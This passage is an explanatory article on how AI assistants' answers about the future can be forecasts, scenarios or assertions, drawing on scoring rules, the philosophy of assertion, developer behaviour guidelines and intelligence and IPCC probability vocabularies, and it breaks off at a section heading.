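# Forecasts, scenarios and assertions in AI assistants' answers about the future

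## Forecasts, scenarios and assertions: definitions and one worked question

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer people's questions in conversation. Many of those questions are about the future, such as whether a recession is coming, who will win an election, or which jobs will still exist in ten years. An assistant can give a probability, a story about how things might go, or a flat statement of what will happen, or mix them in one answer. The difference matters to anyone who acts on the answer. For example, someone deciding whether to take on a mortgage has reason to treat a small chance of mass unemployment differently from a claim that it will happen.

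A *forecast* states how likely an event is, in a number or in words, so that people can later score the statement against the outcome. A *scenario* illustrates one way the future could go, and its writer does not offer it as the expected outcome. An *assertion* presents something as fact, and the speaker is responsible for its truth, though philosophers disagree about what that responsibility involves.

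The question "Will US unemployment exceed 10% before July 2028?" can illustrate forecasts, scenarios and assertions. *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' monthly release of the official US figures, reports a rate of 4.0% for November 2026, with 6.9 million people unemployed in a labour force of 170.5 million. If the labour force stayed the same size, about ten million more people would have to become unemployed for the rate to pass 10%.

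### Three answers and a blend

A forecast might read, "There is a 3% chance that US unemployment will exceed 10% before July 2028." (The 3% is invented.) If the rate then climbs to 11%, the forecaster has had a bad result but has not said anything false, since events with a 3% chance sometimes happen.

A scenario might read: "Imagine that commercial property prices collapse in 2027. Banks take heavy losses and stop lending, firms that cannot refinance close, and by April 2028 unemployment has passed 10%." It gives no probability, and an unemployment rate of 5% in April 2028 would not refute it. The scenario is also consistent with the 3% forecast. It describes only one of several ways unemployment could pass 10% by then, so its probability can be no higher than 3% and is presumably much lower.

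An assertion might read: "No. US unemployment will not exceed 10% before July 2028." At 11%, this speaker was simply wrong.

Now take an answer that blends them:

> US unemployment stood at 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls were flat that month. Commercial property prices fall by 39%, banks cut lending, and layoffs spread through 2027. The Federal Reserve's stress test takes unemployment to 10%. With households also cutting back, the rate passes 10% in spring 2028.

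The opening sentence is a correct assertion. The 39% and the 10% come from a hypothetical recession that the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, designed to test whether 32 large banks could withstand severe losses. In its announcement, the Federal Reserve explicitly warned that the scenarios "are not forecasts". The blended answer omits that warning, so both numbers look like evidence. The wording of the last sentence doesn't show whether it is a confident forecast, the end of a story or a statement of fact. Changing "goes" to "could go" would rule out an assertion, but the reader still couldn't tell whether the sentence was a forecast or a scenario, or whether the chance was 3% or 60%.

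### What would settle the question

Scoring a forecast requires a *resolvable question*, one with a date and criteria that settle whether the answer was yes or no. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, describes the usual form as a yes-or-no question whose answer nobody knows at the time of the forecast but everybody will know conclusively later. The unemployment question comes close to this but still has gaps.

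"US unemployment" has to mean the overall rate, since the rate for teenagers was already 13.5% in November 2026. "Exceed" means the rate must go above 10%, so the answer would be no even if the Federal Reserve's scenario, which peaks at 10%, came true in every detail. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes each month's figure in the following month, so someone has to decide whether a June 2028 figure published in July counts. The Bureau also revises its seasonally adjusted figures every year, going back five years, so a rate of 10.1% could later become 10.0%. A month can also have no figure, as with October 2025, because the Bureau did not collect the data during that autumn's government shutdown.

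A more precise version would ask whether the Bureau's first release shows a seasonally adjusted rate of 10.1% or more for everyone aged 16 and over in any month from December 2026 to June 2028, ignoring months without data. Few people would ask an assistant the question that way, but a probability the assistant gives has no definite meaning unless it refers to some version this specific.

### Statements that are easy to confuse with forecasts

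The Bureau has scheduled its next employment release for 8 January 2027. A sentence reporting this is only partly about the future, because it is an assertion about a plan and is true today if the plan exists, whatever happens in January. "The figures will come out on 8 January" is also a prediction that the plan will hold. The two are interchangeable for most purposes, but the shutdown of 2025 shows that official timetables can fail, so an assistant reporting a launch or election date is more likely to be correct if it uses "scheduled for" instead of "will".

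Official projections are harder to classify. In January 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (2026), which prepares budget and economic estimates for the US Congress, projected that unemployment would average 4.5% in the last quarter of 2027 and 4.4% a year later. The agency sets such figures in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law and calls them highly uncertain. In its February 2026 budget projections, the Congressional Budget Office (2026) says its baseline shows the next ten years if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are, but Congress is free to change those laws. The agency had projected unemployment of 4.6% for the last quarter of 2026; the actual figures for October and November were 4.1% and 4.0%.

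A projection of this kind gives a central value, which is not enough to answer the unemployment question. A central value of 4.5% is compatible with either a 1% or a 5% chance of unemployment passing 10%. The same is true of the figures that the central bank's policymakers publish four times a year, which are the values they regard as most likely, according to the Federal Reserve's *What is the Summary of Economic Projections?* An assistant that reasons "the official projection is 4.5%, so no" has used a central estimate to make an assertion about an extreme outcome. The terms offer little help, since the Congressional Budget Office's January report calls the same set of figures its "latest projections" in one place and its "current forecast" in another.

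A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event if another happens: "If the US enters a recession in 2027, there is a 10% chance that unemployment exceeds 10% before July 2028." A scenario also starts from a supposition but doesn't state a probability. Converting a conditional forecast into a plain forecast requires the probability of the condition. Suppose the chance of a recession is 30% and the chance of unemployment exceeding 10% without one is close to zero (all three probabilities are invented). The overall chance is then 0.30 × 0.10, or about 3%. A reader who forgets the condition and takes the overall chance to be 10% overestimates it more than threefold. If there is no recession, the conditional forecast can't be scored.

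The last confusion, between past and future, is peculiar to language models. A model has a *knowledge cutoff*, a date after which its training data holds little or nothing. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) gives a cutoff of 31 May 2024 for the version of OpenAI's o3 dated 16 April 2025. The model's knowledge was therefore already more than ten months old on that date, and such a gap grows for as long as a model stays in use. Events in the gap have already happened for the user but come after the training data ends. Suppose a model's data ends in January 2026 and a user asks in December 2026 where unemployment will be at the end of the year. The best information in the training data may be the projection of 4.6%. Without a search tool, the assistant may offer that figure as a view of the future, even though the user could quickly look up the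 November rate.

Researchers use this gap to test models. Levy explains that testing human forecasters can mean waiting months or years for events to happen, whereas a model can be scored immediately on questions whose outcomes are already known. Lu did this with 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all dating from after the models' cutoffs, and supplied news summaries filtered by date to keep out the outcomes. The model's answer in such a test is a forecast, because neither its training data nor the supplied news should contain the outcome. In ordinary use, the same answer would be out-of-date information.

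### Calibration and the Brier score

One outcome rarely shows whether a probability was a good one. Levy uses the example of a die: the right forecast for a six is one in six, yet on any single roll the six either comes up or does not, and when it does, a reckless forecast of 100% looks better than the correct one. The remedy is to look at many forecasts together. A forecaster has good *calibration* when stated probabilities agree with frequencies, so that of the events given 70%, about 70% happen. Here is an invented record of 180 forecasts:

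| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

This forecaster is well calibrated up to 70% but overconfident at 90%, where 45 events should have happened and only 35 did. If the events were independent, luck alone would seldom move that count by more than four or five. Checking forecasts of rare events takes a far longer record, because out of a hundred forecasts of 3%, about three events should happen, but two or three could easily happen even if the true chance were 1%.

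Calibration is not the whole of accuracy, however. If half of all the events in some set happen, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and tells nobody anything. The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, fᵢ is the stated probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. One who sorts the same events into a likely group and an unlikely group, and gives well-calibrated forecasts of 90% for the first and 10% for the second, averages 0.09.

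The squaring matters, because it makes honesty the best policy. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance. By saying 70% she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. By saying 100% she expects 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. In general, if she believes p and says q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right depends only on her belief. The second is the penalty for misreporting it, which is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. Some plausible-looking scores lack it. If the score were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do best by exaggerating.

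The formula also shows how the three kinds of statement differ. A forecast supplies a value for f. A flat "no" can count as a forecast of 0%, which scores 0 if the speaker is right and 1 if not. A scenario supplies no value, so it has no Brier score. For rare events, though, the score distinguishes a forecast from an assertion only slightly. Someone who believes that the chance of unemployment above 10% is 3% expects a score of 0.0291 for saying "3%" and 0.0300 for saying "no". The honest answer scores better by less than a thousandth of a point, so training a system only on such scores would do little to favor "3%" over "no". The difference between those answers could matter a great deal to a bank or to a household with a large debt.

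### Why a model can write all three in the same prose

In Lu's outline, language models first learn from large amounts of text which words typically follow which, and further training then teaches them what counts as an appropriate response to a request. The first stage naturally produces fluent sentences, but it does not require a marker for whether a sentence reports a fact, estimates a likelihood or belongs to a story.

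Text written by people does not always contain such a marker in the sentence itself either. In the Federal Reserve's invented recession, the unemployment rate "rises nearly 5.5 percentage points, to a peak of 10 percent". In the Congressional Budget Office's projection, it "reaches 4.6 percent in 2026". Both sentences use the present tense without a hedge (a word such as "might" that weakens a statement), and either could be mistaken for a report of something that has happened. Readers of the originals can rely on a title or on a disclaimer in the previous paragraph. A model that reproduces the style without the disclaimer will write a scenario that looks like a fact, even if every sentence it learned from was properly labelled in the original.

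## What each kind of statement commits a speaker to

"The rate passes 10% in spring 2028" can be a forecast, a line in a story or a statement of fact, depending on what the speaker is doing with the sentence. Philosophers call the things people do by speaking, such as promising, warning or asserting, *speech acts*. For example, "I will repay you on Friday" is a promise when someone says it to a friend, but not when an actor says it on stage.

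Benton and Turri (2014), in *Iffy predictions and proper expectations*, place guessing, predicting, asserting and guaranteeing in one family of speech acts. They all describe how the world is and commit the speaker, to some degree, to the truth of a claim. They differ in how good the speaker's grounds have to be.

### Can anyone assert that it will rain?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues, in an influential account, that people should assert only what they know. Rival accounts require only that the statement be true, or that the speaker reasonably believe it, and some let the standard vary with context. Cariani's *On Predicting* compares such norms to the rules of basketball. A player who takes too many steps with the ball breaks a rule but is still playing basketball. Similarly, someone who states a thing without knowing it has still asserted it, and others can criticize her for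 doing so.

The main evidence for Williamson's account comes from sentences that sound wrong. "She won, but I don't know that she did" would be true if she won without the speaker knowing, yet nobody could sensibly say it. If asserting something presents the speaker as knowing it, the sentence sounds wrong because its second half takes back what the first half implied. The puzzle is a variant of *Moore's paradox*, named after G. E. Moore, who in 1942 discussed sentences such as "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did".

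A person with one ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery has a 99.9999% chance of losing, but it seems wrong for her to state flatly before the draw, "My ticket will not win." A very high probability based only on statistics apparently does not justify an assertion.

"It will rain, but I don't know that it will" sounds just as odd as the sentence about winning. But if assertion requires knowledge and nobody knows the future, even "The shop will open at nine" breaks the rule. One solution is to say that knowledge does not require certainty, so someone who has read the sign on the door does know when the shop will open. Another is to require only that assertions be true, as Matt Weiner does. In an example of his that Cariani discusses, a naval officer asserts that the French will attack at nightfall. When a colleague asks how he knows, he replies that he doesn't know, but that his prediction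 is that they will. Cariani points out that the officer has changed his wording by the time he admits ignorance. "They will attack, but I don't know that they will" still sounds wrong. This is a good reply, but it relies on how sentences sound, and Weiner hears some of them differently.

A speaker might say flatly that "US unemployment will not exceed 10% before July 2028" while putting the chance of being wrong at 3%. If the 97% comes only from counting past recessions, the speaker is in much the same position as the ticket holder. An economist with a detailed understanding of the labour market might have a better claim to know. If truth is the only requirement, the answer is proper as long as the rate stays at or below 10%, but the speaker can't check that in advance. If reasonable belief is enough, the answer is proper if a 97% chance makes it reasonable to believe something outright.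 Under all of these accounts, saying that unemployment "will not" exceed 10% is different from saying that it is "97% likely not to".

### "She will win" and "I predict that she will win"

Benton and Turri argue that a person may predict something if she considers it more likely than not and her evidence supports that expectation. This is a lower standard than knowledge. In their view, a prediction doesn't have to be about the future, because people can sensibly say "I predict that Boston won" about a game that is already over. They rank predictions and related statements by what each requires: a guess needs no evidence, a prediction needs a supported expectation, an assertion needs knowledge, and a guarantee requires the speaker to know that she knows.

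Cariani noticed that "I predict that she will win, but I don't know that she will" sounds fine, while "She will win, but I don't know that she will" does not. Likewise, the ticket holder may say "I predict that my ticket will not win" but not "My ticket will not win." He concludes that a plain "will" sentence is usually both a prediction and an assertion, while "I predict" allows a speaker to predict without asserting.

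Context can make a statement a mere prediction, just as "I predict" does. In Benton and Turri's example, someone asks about a close election, "Whom do you predict will win?" The answer "Obama will win" is then a mere prediction, and it would be strange to respond with "How do you know?" An assistant's plain "will" may therefore be acceptable after "Who do you think will win?" but too strong after "Who will be president in 2029?" Either answer becomes a flat assertion if someone quotes it without the question.

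Cariani also amends the standard by requiring that the available evidence leave the question open and that there be a serious possibility of settling it later. It is odd, for example, to predict that it is raining while looking at the rain. He also allows predictions that are less likely than not, as long as they are more likely than each alternative. A football fan may predict that Spain will win the World Cup even if they would not bet on Spain against all the other teams combined.

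By this standard, "I predict that Spain will win" could reflect a probability of 20%, if no other team's chances are as good. On a yes-or-no question, "I predict that unemployment will stay below 10%" would be as proper at 51% as at 97%. Someone deciding whether to take on a debt would therefore learn little more from "I predict" than from "will", although "I predict" is the more modest claim. Predictions can also conflict with each other. Benton and Turri acknowledge that a person about to roll a die may expect of each number that it won't come up, although one of the six must. Numerical forecasts avoid this conflict, because six chances of one in six add up to one.

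A speaker who gives a numerical forecast, such as "There is a 3% chance", presents the number as the one her evidence supports and accepts that it will count for or against her record. No single outcome can make the forecast false, and Horowitz (2026), in *Guesswork*, calls it "somewhat mysterious" in what sense a degree of belief can be right or wrong. The speaker can naturally add "but I don't know whether it will happen", but it would be odd for her to add "but I have no reason to think so".

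Scenarios pass every version of the test. Nobody would object to "Imagine that property prices collapse in 2027, though I don't believe they will." The writer of a scenario is still committed to some claims, such as that the events are possible and that each step could plausibly lead to the next. A scenario in which banks cut lending after heavy losses is a bad one if such banks would in fact go on lending as before, even though the writer never claimed that the losses would occur.

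Predictions can also be in the present tense, as scenarios and official projections are. In Benton and Turri's example, a climatologist says of the decades before 2100, "The polar caps completely melt". The same sentence would be a scenario if it began with "Imagine that".

### Does an assistant assert anything?

These accounts assume a speaker who knows things, expects things and can be held responsible for what she says. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can be such a speaker. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn require that a system's outputs have the function of describing the world, and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with rules. They argue that a model that has only learned to continue texts fails the first requirement. Further training for accurate answers makes it more plausible that a model meets it.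 The second requirement is harder to meet. A user can complain or switch to a competitor, but it is unclear whether this penalizes the assistant or only the company that sells it.

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues on other grounds that language models cannot assert anything. In his view, performing a speech act such as assertion requires understanding other minds, which requires understanding causal relations, and language models cannot learn or understand those. Evidence that a model does understand causal relations would undermine this argument.

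However, assistants' answers play much of the role that assertions play between people, because people ask assistants questions to find things out, developers train assistants to answer truthfully, and users object when an answer is false. An intermediate position, modelled on how children learn to assert, treats a chatbot's statements as an early or partial form of assertion.

Somebody also has to be responsible if the statement is false. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a chatbot does not speak for its developer as a press officer speaks for a company, and that responsibility seems to fall on the chatbot itself. Either chatbots do not really speak, then, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility, and both conclusions are uncomfortable.

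Mallory (2023) avoids the choice by treating conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. Users pretend they are talking to someone but can still learn from the exchange, much as they do from measuring instruments and scientific models. Mallory then has to explain how a claim made within the make-believe can support a belief about the real world.

The comparison with instruments suggests that this debate matters less for forecasts than for assertions. A thermometer asserts nothing, yet people can check its readings and decide how far to trust them. Similarly, anyone can compute the Brier score of a system's forecasts without deciding whether the system is a speaker. The flat statement "Unemployment will not exceed 10%" gives no probability to check, so the reader relies more on someone taking responsibility for it. If nobody does, assistants have a reason to prefer probabilities,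 or to cite an institution that will answer for the claim.

### Moore's paradox in twelve language models

Researchers can test whether models recognize what an assertion requires, whether or not models can assert anything themselves. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether a speaker made sense, using 200 sentences of the form "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Eleven of the models had publicly downloadable weights, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones ("but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("but it isn't"), which is how people rank them too.

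The researchers then changed only the situation. A teacher asks Robin to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds, "but I don't believe that." This is no longer odd, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit anyone to it. Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering and by 40 when they did not. For the coherent sentence, the same change raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. Most of the models could therefore treat the same words as an assertion in one context and not in another, as a reader of scenarios has to do.

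A further experiment suggests that the models had learned this as a rule about a famous puzzle. Zheng and colleagues asked each model how likely Robin would be to say various sentences in 12 different situations, and then which situations would explain her having said them. A consistent model would give matching answers. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe it is" in that situation, yet many accepted it as an explanation when given the sentence. Among the situations a model had ruled out when predicting what Robin would say, the share it accepted when explaining what she had said ranged from 2% to 34% across model families without reasoning, and from 27% to 58% with reasoning. The written reasoning of the Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by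 name more than 89% of the time.

The study has limited bearing on answers about the future because all the sentences described the present state of some object, and the models judged what Robin said instead of producing their own statements. The results don't show that an assistant keeps track of which of its own sentences are assertions, but they give some reason to doubt that a model that can explain the distinction between a scenario and a forecast will also apply it when writing.

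### Probabilities of words and probabilities of events

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word, or part of a word, and then choosing one. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that it is a mistake to assume these probabilities are forecasts, because a probability attached to a word can mean three different things. If someone asks a model "Will there be a recession?", for example, the probability it gives to the word "Yes" may not be its estimate of how likely a recession is.

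They illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time (an invented figure). A model that has learned to continue texts will complete "The coin landed on" according to what people write. If writers mention heads more often than the coin lands heads, the model might give "heads" a probability of 85%, which describes language use. If someone instead asks the model to predict the next toss, the best answer is always "heads", so a model trained to give correct answers should put a probability of 100% on that word. Neither figure is the coin's probability of landing heads. The straightforward way to get that is to ask for the probability and have the model write "70%".

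The 100% is not a sign of overconfidence. If the coin lands heads with probability p and the model answers "heads" with probability q, the expected share of correct answers is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model is rewarded for predicting each toss correctly. The model does best by always answering "heads", which is right 70% of the time. If it instead answered "heads" 70% of the time, to match the coin, it would be right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Whenever heads is more likely than tails, the model's expected accuracy rises the more often it answers "heads". Rewarding correct answers therefore pushes the probability that the model says "heads" away from the probability that the coin lands heads. Asking the model for the probability removes this conflict, because the most accurate answer is then "70%", and the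 Brier score gives that answer the best expected score.

The language figure is also unreliable because people usually don't write down what they take for granted. Wagner and Abend cite research in which models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a ripe banana is yellow. Something similar probably holds for the economy, since a year of steady 4% unemployment gives people less to write about than a crash.

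For the unemployment question, the three meanings could each give a different result. Texts about the economy might continue with a crash 15% of the time, the best one-word answer is "No", and the chance of the event might be 3% (both percentages are invented). Making the model answer "Yes" in 3% of conversations would not help. Each user sees only one conversation, so three users in a hundred would get a confident prediction of mass unemployment and the rest would get a confident denial. Wagner and Abend make the same point about a model that asserts that the Earth is flat as often as survey respondents do. They propose putting the uncertainty into the answer itself.

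Their argument also affects how researchers judge hedging. Some studies compare how cautiously a model words an answer with its word probabilities, and conclude that the model hedges too much if it writes "I think" before an answer it would give nearly every time. Wagner and Abend call this a category error. A model may be almost certain to name one birth date because it has no better candidate, and still have only a modest chance of being right. They also count the overconfidence that other researchers find in word probabilities as support for their theory. This support is weaker than the rest of their argument, because a model that was simply overconfident would produce the same pattern.

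Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models write down are often poorly calibrated, although they cite research that found them better than word probabilities. A written "3%" is also only text, which a model could produce out of habit. The argument shows that an assistant has to state its forecast for the user to have one, but only a record of outcomes can show whether the stated number is any good.

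### What developers ask of their assistants

Anthropic trains Claude using a published document that describes how it should behave. *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, generally favors good judgment over strict rules and explains its reasons so that Claude can apply them to new cases. It asks Claude to be calibrated, expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. A flat "no" to a question about unemployment would fall short of this standard if Claude's evidence supported only 97% confidence. "Very unlikely" might meet it if readers understood the phrase to mean something like 3%.

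These honesty norms apply to *sincere assertions*, which are genuine first-person claims that something is true, but not to *performative assertions*, which both sides understand are not direct expressions of Claude's own views. If a user asks for a persuasive essay, Claude may argue for a position it does not hold. Claude may also answer within a framework that is clear from the context. For example, if a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can give the traditional meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, and the user can still ask about that directly.

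Suppose a user writes, "Give me a scenario in which US unemployment passes 10% by spring 2028." Claude can describe a property crash and a wave of bank losses in declarative sentences, without hedges or probabilities, because both Claude and the user know this is a story. If the user then asks, "How likely is that?", they are asking for Claude's own view, so the answer is sincere and should be calibrated. The tarot example also applies to questions about somebody else's scenario. If the user asks how high unemployment goes in the Federal Reserve's hypothetical recession, "It reaches 10%" is an honest answer.

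If the user instead asks "What will happen to jobs?" and Claude responds with the same story, nobody has agreed to a performance, so the sentences count as sincere assertions, and they are badly calibrated. The blended answer about property prices and layoffs fails for this reason, though nearly the same text would be acceptable if the user had asked for a scenario.

The distinction between sincere and performative assertion works well for a whole essay or story, but it is less clear how to apply it to a text that switches between fact and invention from one sentence to the next. A scenario usually contains some real facts, such as the 4.0% unemployment rate of November 2026, and readers will reasonably take these as true. The shared understanding that a scenario is invented can also fade during a long conversation. A user who asked for a scenario at the start might later ask, "So when do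 the layoffs begin?" and could mean either in the story or in the world. The tarot user might also ask whether the card means that she will lose her job. Claude could answer within the framework of tarot, but she might be about to make plans based on the answer.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. A central element is the "chain of command", which determines whose instructions prevail when they conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains how this applies to defaults. Only explicit instructions can override the default of truthfulness. Defaults of tone and style are weaker, so hints in the conversation are enough for the assistant to depart from them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists the rule against lying at the stronger level and the rule about expressing uncertainty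 at the weaker one.

An explicit request for a scenario therefore clearly permits invented events. The ranking is less helpful when a user seems impatient and wants a short answer. Under the 2025 arrangement, the assistant could treat the impatience as a reason to drop a hedge but not to state a falsehood. Shortening "There is a 3% chance" to "No" arguably does both. If the assistant believes the answer is very probably no, "No" is not a lie, but on Williamson's account of assertion the assistant would be claiming knowledge it lacks.

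OpenAI revised the document on 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Premises matter in questions about the future because they can present a possibility as settled, as in "When unemployment passes 10% next year, which jobs will go first?" An assistant that treats this premise as a framework for the conversation, as in the tarot example, would answer the question as asked and leave the false impression in place. It could instead say first that such a rise is unlikely, then answer the question supposing it happens.

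Both companies describe how they want their models to behave and acknowledge that the models do not always behave that way. Measurement is needed to determine whether assistants hedge as the documents prescribe. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI also lists communicating uncertainty well among the skills that it does not expect to reduce entirely to explicit rules.

The hardest problem arises when text leaves the conversation. Suppose the user who asked for a scenario pastes it into a newsletter without mentioning the request. The assistant made no sincere assertion, and the user may not have meant to mislead anyone, but the newsletter's readers see a confident account of mass unemployment in 2028. Published scenarios have circulated as predictions in a similar way. OpenAI notes that an assistant rarely knows how people will later use its answers. A definition based on what speaker and listener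 both understand doesn't account for readers who were never part of the conversation.

Askell and Carlsmith's guidance on avoiding harm is somewhat broader, because it covers deceptive or harmful essays and summaries as well as Claude's own statements. Under it, Claude weighs how probable and how severe a harm is, and whether Claude would cause it directly or only contribute to what someone else does. A short story for a class would hardly need a warning, but a realistic account of a named bank collapsing next month might, since readers who took it for news could withdraw their money. Users who copy the story are more likely to keep a warning in its title, such as "An invented scenario, not a forecast", than one in the assistant's introductory remarks.

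## Standard probability words and scenario labels in intelligence and climate reports

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the other man, who had thought the phrase meant much lower odds. As Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability*, he then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had really agreed on the others.

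Kent wanted readers to distinguish three statements a briefing officer might make about an aerial photograph. "There is a new airfield here" reports what the camera recorded. "It is almost certainly a military airfield" is an estimate about something already true or false, and Kent puts its probability at about 90%. "They will probably lengthen the runways" concerns a decision the other government may not have made yet, so nobody can know the answer. People ask AI assistants many questions about decisions nobody has made yet, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates next year.

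Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, first listed eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than their evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and settled on five levels: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They reserved "possible" for events whose odds they could not estimate. Kent notes that any horse in a ten-horse race can possibly win, even one with three legs. He and Foster also banned adding adjectives to it, as in "serious possibility", because they imply odds without specifying them.

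Kent also noticed a problem with stacked hedges. If "we believe" means 75% and "likely" means 75%, then "we believe it is likely" could mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Writers almost never intend this. They add "we believe" out of modesty, so Kent would count only the "likely". When an assistant writes "I think it will probably happen", its reader likewise can't tell whether to count one hedge or both.

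Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that his definitions gave language a bogus precision. Kent gave up trying to get everyone to agree on a vocabulary. Wark's survey in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. According to an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, partly because of dissatisfaction with the intelligence reaching the White House.

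### Two official scales

US intelligence agencies share a standard list of probability words, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own list. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines its terms.

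| Directive 203 | Range | IPCC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | very unlikely | 0–10% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 0–33% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely | 66–100% |
| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | very likely | 90–100% |
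| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | virtually certain | 99–100% |

Climate scientists describe both a 40% chance and a 60% chance as "about as likely as not", while intelligence analysts call the first "unlikely" and the second "likely". The directive's bands are adjacent, but the IPCC's categories overlap, so an event with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely" in an IPCC report. "Likely" there sets only a minimum probability, although a reader might reasonably guess that the authors would have written "very likely" if they could have justified it.

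The invented 3% chance that US unemployment will exceed 10% is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale. On the directive's scale it is "almost no chance", because "very unlikely" starts at 5%. Even if an assistant chose its words carefully from one scale, it would mislead a user who knew the other.

### Likelihood and confidence

Both institutions ask authors to distinguish how likely an event is from how good the evidence is. If a coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, and the evidence for this is strong. For a badly bent coin that nobody has tossed, 50% is also a reasonable forecast if you don't know which side it favors, but the evidence is weak.

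The difference shows up as soon as you learn something new. A simple rule, which treats every possible bias as equally likely at the start, estimates the chance of heads as

(heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

A single head raises the forecast from 50% to 50.05% for the well-tested coin and from 50% to 67% for the bent one. Someone who has to bet immediately has no reason to treat the two coins differently, but someone who can wait or investigate has much more to gain from doing so with the bent coin. The same applies to a household deciding whether to take on a mortgage now or in six months.

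Under Directive 203, an analyst may write that a government has a roughly even chance of falling and that she has low confidence in this judgment, but not in the same sentence. The rule is meant to prevent confusion between likelihood and confidence. IPCC authors choose from five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence, its consistency, and how much the experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell them not to treat these levels as probabilities.

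An intelligence analyst could give the bent coin even odds with low confidence. Under IPCC guidance, authors should normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high, and they should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. They would describe the evidence as limited instead.

The analyst's practice seems more useful for an assistant, because a user who has to decide today will act on some probability even if the assistant doesn't give one. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. But the IPCC's warning matters, because 50% is not a neutral answer. For example, someone who knows nothing about a ten-horse race shouldn't give each horse a 50% chance of winning.

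Both systems have problems in practice. According to the National Intelligence University, analysts have struggled with confidence levels because the directive doesn't define them, and the university asks whether agencies should use them at all. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, describes similar criticism that IPCC authors have applied the panel's scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

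The meaning of the IPCC's likelihoods is also debatable. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that IPCC authors calculate them with two kinds of statistics based on different interpretations of probability. He concludes that the likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to some method. If he is right, "very likely" in an IPCC report doesn't mean quite the same thing as Kent's betting odds, even where the percentages match.

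### What readers make of the words

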